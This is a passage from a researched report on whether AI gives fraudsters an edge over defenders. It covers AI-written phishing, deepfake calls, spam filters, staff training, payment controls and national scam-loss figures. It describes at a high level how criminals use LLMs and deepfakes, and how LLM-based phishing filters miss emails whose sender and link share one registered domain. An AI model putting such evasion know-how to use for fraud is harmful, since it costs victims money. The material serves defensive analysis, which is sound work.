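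Hoxhunt's figures are still the closest thing to a 2026 update of the Barracuda study, and they cover the emails that the study could not include. Hoxhunt sells training against phishing, so it has an interest in reporting a surge. But the same report gave low figures for the first 11 months of 2025, which do little to help it sell training, and contrasted them with "headlines and hyped-up marketing campaigns". This makes its low figures for 2025 easier to believe than KnowBe4's high ones, though neither set is a good estimate of AI's share of successful fraud.

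Some vendor statistics look better supported than they are because people keep repeating them. A press release in Security Today's *82 Percent of Phishing Emails Used AI* (2025) announced KnowBe4's figure of 82%, which came from the company's own product data. *SoK*, an academic survey of LLM-generated phishing first released in 2025, later gave 82.6%. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026) describes a report in which the software company Kaseya cites "industry research" for a figure of 83%. All three figures probably come from the same measurement.

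A figure's meaning can also change when another source repeats it. *SoK* attributes $10.3 million in losses to phishing "involving LLMs", but that amount matches the FBI's total for phishing complaints that mention any kind of AI. KnowBe4's *What AI Can't Hide When It Writes a Phishing Email* presents click rates of 54% for AI phishing and 12% for traditional phishing as "industry data". Those rates come from Heiding and colleagues' small experiment with volunteers, not from real criminal campaigns.

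### What criminals use AI for

Criminals seem to use LLMs mainly to tidy up their emails and produce many versions of them. Hao and colleagues found that AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than human-written ones, but conveyed no more urgency, which is one of the main ways fraudsters pressure victims. Some of the spam consisted of the same message in slightly different words. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) suggests that attackers were testing which wording got past filters and drew the most clicks. In January 2024, the NCSC had forecast the improvement in language.

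However, AI helps more by personalising emails than by improving their language. In the experiments, clicks rose when an email contained facts about the recipient, but criminals appear to make little use of this. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared LLM-written test emails with 3,937 real ones reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association. Only 8.6% of the real emails were personalised, compared with 75–92% of the test emails. The researchers classed all of the real emails as spear phishing, so they evidently used a looser definition than usual. Some of the real emails date from before LLMs were widely available, so 8.6% may be too low for 2026.

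Hoxhunt's more recent evidence supports this. Its analysts found that automatic personalisation was fairly common but often went wrong, leaving unfilled placeholders such as "##victimdomain##" where the victim's organisation should have been named. These mistakes were as frequent at the end of 2025 as at the beginning. An attacker who used a capable LLM to research each target and write each email would have no placeholders to fill, so criminals were apparently still using mail merge, as ordinary marketers do, and the method that did best in experiments was not yet common.

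Criminals can also buy LLM services made for crime. To test whether the output of these services was appearing in real attacks, *Malla* (2024) had them write phishing emails and web pages, then searched collections of real phishing for close matches and found none. The test was weak because an LLM can word the same lure in many ways, and it is now almost three years old.

Deepfakes remain a minority method even in fraud carried out through calls. KnowBe4's *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2026) puts them at just under 5% of call-based attacks on Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat and video program. In 65% of the deepfake calls, the attackers played fixed audio clips, mostly to impersonate senior people. But in one case KnowBe4 describes, an attacker posing as IT support used a synthetic voice that could answer questions live, and took over the victim's Microsoft account. That removes one weakness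 of the Arup method, in which the figures on screen couldn't hold a conversation.

Phishing counts suggest that AI has so far replaced human-written phishing more than it has added to it. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2026) gives 425,808 attacks for June 2026, the highest monthly figure in more than three years but well below the 597,789 in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. The number of phishing email campaigns reported to APWG fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026, even though Hoxhunt saw its surge in AI-written emails during that time. It then recovered to 83,951. APWG warns that these counts are incomplete because mail systems sometimes stop people from forwarding phishing emails to it.

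The most costly online fraud also still depends on human labour. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, and the FBI attributes most of these scams to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that force trafficking victims to carry them out. These workers may well use LLMs to write their messages. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of mobile messaging scams that people had posted on Reddit, describes a mix of human operators and LLMs as plausible, but the researchers could not tell which messages an LLM had written.

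## Whether defences lag behind

If "first" means the largest gain in effectiveness, attackers are ahead only if AI has helped them more than defences have improved. An AI-written email or a deepfake may have to get past a mail filter, a person, a company's payment rules and a bank before the attacker gets any money.

### Filters

The worst result for defenders comes from the German university trial, where the university's commercial spam filter flagged one of the 3,949 emails that Czybik and colleagues tested on it. The filter did not affect the click rates in the main trial, because the researchers had put their server on its list of trusted senders.

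Filters would probably block a real campaign somewhat more often. The links in the test emails led to a harmless training page, so filters that check links for malware or fake login forms had nothing to detect. The team also reused a small set of sender names, which they say could have been used to block the campaign reliably once somebody noticed the pattern. That helps against a criminal who emails thousands of people, but not against one who writes to a single finance director.

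LLMs do much better as filters, at least in tests. Heiding and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 363 phishing emails, and it flagged 97.25% of them. It caught all 301 that an AI had written, and its ten misses were all among 53 everyday phishing emails. It flagged none of the legitimate emails. Screening 1,000 emails cost between $3 and $9, depending on the model. Detection also varied greatly by model, and GPT-4o caught only 15% of the AI-written emails aimed at real people.

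However, the test included only 18 legitimate emails. The filter blocked none of them, but with so small a sample, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 15%. If an employee received 1,000 emails, ten of them phishing, a filter with that rate would catch nearly all the phishing but also block about 150 legitimate messages. Even at 1%, it would block about ten, or roughly one for every phishing email it caught. Few companies would accept losing genuine invoices or customer enquiries at that rate.

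A much larger test suggests this is a real problem. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model than the one Heiding's team used, blocked 96.9% of the phishing emails but also 70.2% of the legitimate ones, averaged over six sets of general instructions.

More specific instructions helped. When Litvak told GPT-4o-mini to check whether the links in an email matched the sender's domain, it blocked 93.7% of the phishing and only 3.8% of the legitimate mail. But almost all the legitimate emails in the test linked to the sender's own domain. With the same instructions, the model blocked 72 of 100 legitimate emails that linked elsewhere, as they do when a colleague shares a Google document. It also caught only 30% of phishing emails in which the attacker had registered one domain for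 both the sender and the link. The German emails were of this kind, so this check would not have stopped them.

Litvak's models were given only the email itself. A working filter can also check a domain's registration date or open a link in an isolated environment. Litvak thinks tools like these are probably necessary.

*SoK* compared ten phishing detectors, and nine scored lower on LLM-written emails than on human-written ones. The two sets of emails differed in other ways too, so AI authorship may not be the cause. A more controlled comparison kept the prompts the same and changed only the LLM that wrote the emails. One detector caught 7.4% of the phishing that a DeepSeek model wrote, while another caught 87.8%. The researchers tested only the text, without the other signals mail providers use, and they warn against concluding that deployed defences have failed to improve.

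There is less evidence about filters in daily use. Barracuda's filters caught the AI-written spam that Hao and colleagues studied, and Litvak notes that Gmail and Outlook now offer LLM features that flag suspicious messages. Neither fact shows how much AI-written phishing still reaches inboxes. The German result comes from a filter in daily use, but at only one university.

### People

Many employers try to train staff to catch the phishing emails that filters miss. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) followed more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health through eight months of simulated phishing in 2023. The organisation randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of training or to none. The click rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower among trained employees than among untrained ones.

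The choice of email mattered far more. About 2% of employees clicked on a request to reset their Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on a message about vacation policy.

The effect was small partly because people saw the training page only after clicking, and over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail a later test, though they may have been more careful to begin with. Litvak cites another controlled study, by Rozema and Davis, in which training had no significant effect on 12,511 employees.

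*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports more encouraging results. At an organisation with more than 1,300 employees, the share who fell for simulated phishing dropped from 8.5% in January to 2.8% in August, then averaged 4.2% in the last quarter. But the whole workforce took part, and easier emails in a given month could lower the rate even if employees had learned nothing. The researchers say their design reduced such problems but did not remove them. The randomised trial is better evidence, given how much the choice of email mattered at UC San Diego Health.

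Training was therefore a weak defence before AI-written phishing became common. AI makes this weakness more damaging because it can easily write each recipient a story as tempting as the vacation policy was to hospital staff.

People often fail to recognise deepfakes. Barrington, Cooper and Farid reported in 2025 that listeners took a cloned voice for the real person about 80% of the time, and correctly identified AI voices only about 60% of the time. Detection software is also less accurate outside the laboratory. On *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a collection of deepfakes that circulated online in 2024, open-source detectors scored about half as high for both video and audio as they had on earlier test sets. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. Newer fakes and detectors may have changed these figures.

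Even a good deepfake detector would have the same problem as a mail filter. If a company holds 100,000 video calls a year and one is a deepfake, a detector with a 1% false positive rate raises about 1,000 false alarms. Detection is therefore more useful for examining a suspicious call than for monitoring every call.

### Payment rules and logins

Some defences work even if nobody can recognise the fake. In second-channel verification, an employee checks a request by ringing the number in the company's own directory. This works because a fraudster controls the incoming message or call but not that number. An employee who rings a number given in the message loses that protection.

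Two-person approval requires one employee to enter a payment and another to release it. The second person has to check the request independently, because otherwise the fraudster needs to deceive only one of them. At Arup, the fraudsters told several employees to attend the meeting, so a second approver could have seen the same fake finance chief and approved the payment.

Phishing-resistant login, such as a passkey or a hardware security key, protects accounts in a similar way. The user's device holds a secret that works only with the website where the user registered it. On a lookalike site, the device gives the attacker nothing usable, even if the victim believes the site is real. A code sent by text message is weaker, because a victim can type it into the fake site and the attacker can immediately enter it on the real one.

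Czybik and colleagues regard technical controls, including multi-factor login, as the most reliable protection against phishing. These controls would not have helped Arup, where the employee had authority to make payments and the fraudsters did not need to steal a password.

A single question can be enough to expose a fake. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that a caller with a cloned voice had contacted a Ferrari executive, posing as the carmaker's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive became suspicious and asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

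That defence depended on one person's suspicion. The Arup employee was suspicious too, until the video call. A rule that somebody must ring the finance chief on the number in the directory before the first large transfer to any new account would have stopped the transfers. The rule must cover confidential and urgent requests too, since fraudsters usually describe theirs that way.

None of these measures depends on AI, and AI has not made them less sound, but criminals can look for ways around them. In the case KnowBe4 described, attackers used a synthetic voice to pose as IT support and took over an employee's account, so the rules also have to cover help desks and password resets. Private individuals have no second approver, which leaves them more dependent on their bank.

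### Banks and recovery

Banks can sometimes stop or recover a payment after a victim has been deceived. In the United States, the FBI uses a process called the Financial Fraud Kill Chain to ask banks to freeze stolen money before criminals move it on. This works only if victims report the fraud quickly. The Arup employee made transfers over about a week before discovering the fraud, but police recovered the money in the Singapore deepfake case of March 2025.

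Singapore also tries to intervene earlier. Fintech News Singapore reports that banks flagged likely victims, that more than 14,200 of them received text alerts in the first half of 2025, and that this helped avert S$145 million in losses. Since July 2025, the police have also been able to block a person's transfers when they believe that person is about to pay a scammer.

Some defenders use the same kind of AI as the fraudsters. According to *Targeting scams* (2026), a report by the Australian government's National Anti-Scam Centre, Commonwealth Bank uses thousands of AI chatbots to keep scammers talking and learn their methods, and feeds what it learns into its fraud detection in near real time. The telecoms company TPG says its chatbots have taken up seven months of scammers' time. The companies don't say how much money this has saved.

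British banks do better against unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal makes the payment without the customer's consent, than against authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which the criminal deceives the customer into paying. Payment Expert (2026) reports that the industry prevented £1.68 billion of fraud in 2025, or 70p in every £1 attempted. That rate matches the reported losses only if it covers unauthorised fraud alone. Losses from unauthorised fraud fell 5% to £703.4 million, while APP losses rose 19% to £576.4 million.

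Banks seem better at spotting a criminal who pretends to be the customer than a real customer who has believed a lie. This is probably the best evidence that defences lag in social engineering, though it doesn't show that AI is the reason. In City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* (2026), the trade body UK Finance says AI has lowered the barrier to entry for criminals, but it doesn't estimate how much of the rise in fraud losses AI caused.

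### What national totals show

If "first" means most damage, falling losses would seem to count against the attackers, and rising losses in their favour. Three countries with coordinated programmes against scams reported different results for 2025:

| Country | Losses in 2025 | Change from 2024 | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | A$2.18 billion | +7.8% | Scams reported to five organisations |
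| United Kingdom | £1.28 billion | +4% | Payment fraud, including card fraud |
| Singapore | S$913.1 million | −17.9% | Scams reported to police |

The UK total is from PYMNTS's *UK APP Fraud Jumps 19% as Scammers Abuse Online Platforms* (2026), and the Singapore total is from The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026).

More recent figures are better for defenders. Singapore's losses fell again in the first half of 2026, from S$500.2 million to S$410.6 million, according to Xinhua's *Singapore Scam, Cybercrime Cases Fall 17.9 Pct In H1* (2026). In Australia, losses reported to Scamwatch, one of the five sources in the national total, were 17% lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Thousands of scam websites taken down as online scams continue to cost* (2026).

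Criminals in all three countries can use much the same AI tools, yet the totals moved in different directions, so AI can't be the only important influence. Australian losses were 29.7% below their 2022 peak, according to ACCC's *Continued action critical to combat fraud as annual scam losses exceed* (2026). They fell as LLMs became widely available, but might have fallen further without AI.

Policy changed at the same time. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) credits the latest fall partly to orders requiring Apple, Google and Meta to act against impersonation scams. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of APP fraud, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. An independent study for the regulator found that Britain's APP policies reduced losses in their first year, and Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud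 falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) gives a headline figure of £73 million. This is hard to reconcile with the 19% rise in 2025 unless the two figures cover different periods or payments, or losses would have risen more without the policies. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) says that victims got back 88% of eligible losses in the first year, but that reimbursement isn't stopping the fraud.

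Totals also hide changes in the mix of crimes. Singapore's losses fell in 2025 even though cases of criminals impersonating government officials more than doubled. In Australia, investment scam losses fell 11.4%, while payment redirection, the category closest to BEC, rose 9.3% to A$166.8 million. One Australian regulator also introduced a simpler online reporting form, which may have raised its figures.

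### Whether defenders could have a head start

Software security is a useful comparison for the claim that fraud is the clearest case of attackers adopting AI first. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, so that they could secure their software. A defender who finds a flaw first can write a patch, which protects every computer that installs it from attacks on that flaw. Many organisations install patches late, which reduces the benefit of the head start, but the fix can be permanent.

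People have no comparable flaw that can be fixed. In an eight-month trial at UC San Diego Health, more than half of the employees clicked on at least one simulated phishing email, and passing one test did little to predict whether they would pass the next. An employer therefore can't solve the problem by training a small group of vulnerable staff. Early access to a better phishing model would let it write more realistic exercises, but these would not help much if training had as little effect as it did in that trial.

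A head start is more feasible for the systems around the person. *SoK*'s results suggest that detectors can fail when a different LLM writes the email, so mail providers could benefit from testing their filters against a new model before its release. Banks could do the same with new face-swapping tools and their identity checks. But a fraudster doesn't need the latest model. The German team used small open-weight models, and a recording was enough for the Arup fraud, so holding back a powerful new model would give defenders less of an advantage here than in software security. In this respect fraud favours attackers more clearly, though call-back rules and phishing-resistant logins don't depend on knowing in advance what attackers will use.

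### Technology and deployment

Defenders lack some of the technology they need. No test described here shows a filter that reliably catches a one-off, personalised email from a new domain while letting nearly all legitimate mail through. Detecting a cloned voice during a live call also remains difficult.

Much of the remaining lag is in deploying defences that already exist, such as passkeys and call-back rules, which any company can adopt. By the end of 2025, 82% of Australia's customer-owned banks had introduced a check that warns customers when the name they enter doesn't match the account. Fraudsters can still choose an account at one of the remaining banks.

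Laws can also lag. Australia passed its Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025 to impose duties on whole industries, but by March 2026 the government had not designated banks, telecoms companies or digital platforms as subject to it. The Financial Rights Legal Centre's *Wrong direction* (2026) described the law as "gathering dust". Singapore moved faster, but its police had issued only two orders blocking transfers by 21 August 2025, seven weeks after gaining the power to issue them.

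Heiding and colleagues think deployment may favour attackers, but criminals have also been slow to deploy AI. The mail-merge errors Hoxhunt found suggest that many criminals were still not using automated research at the end of 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release.
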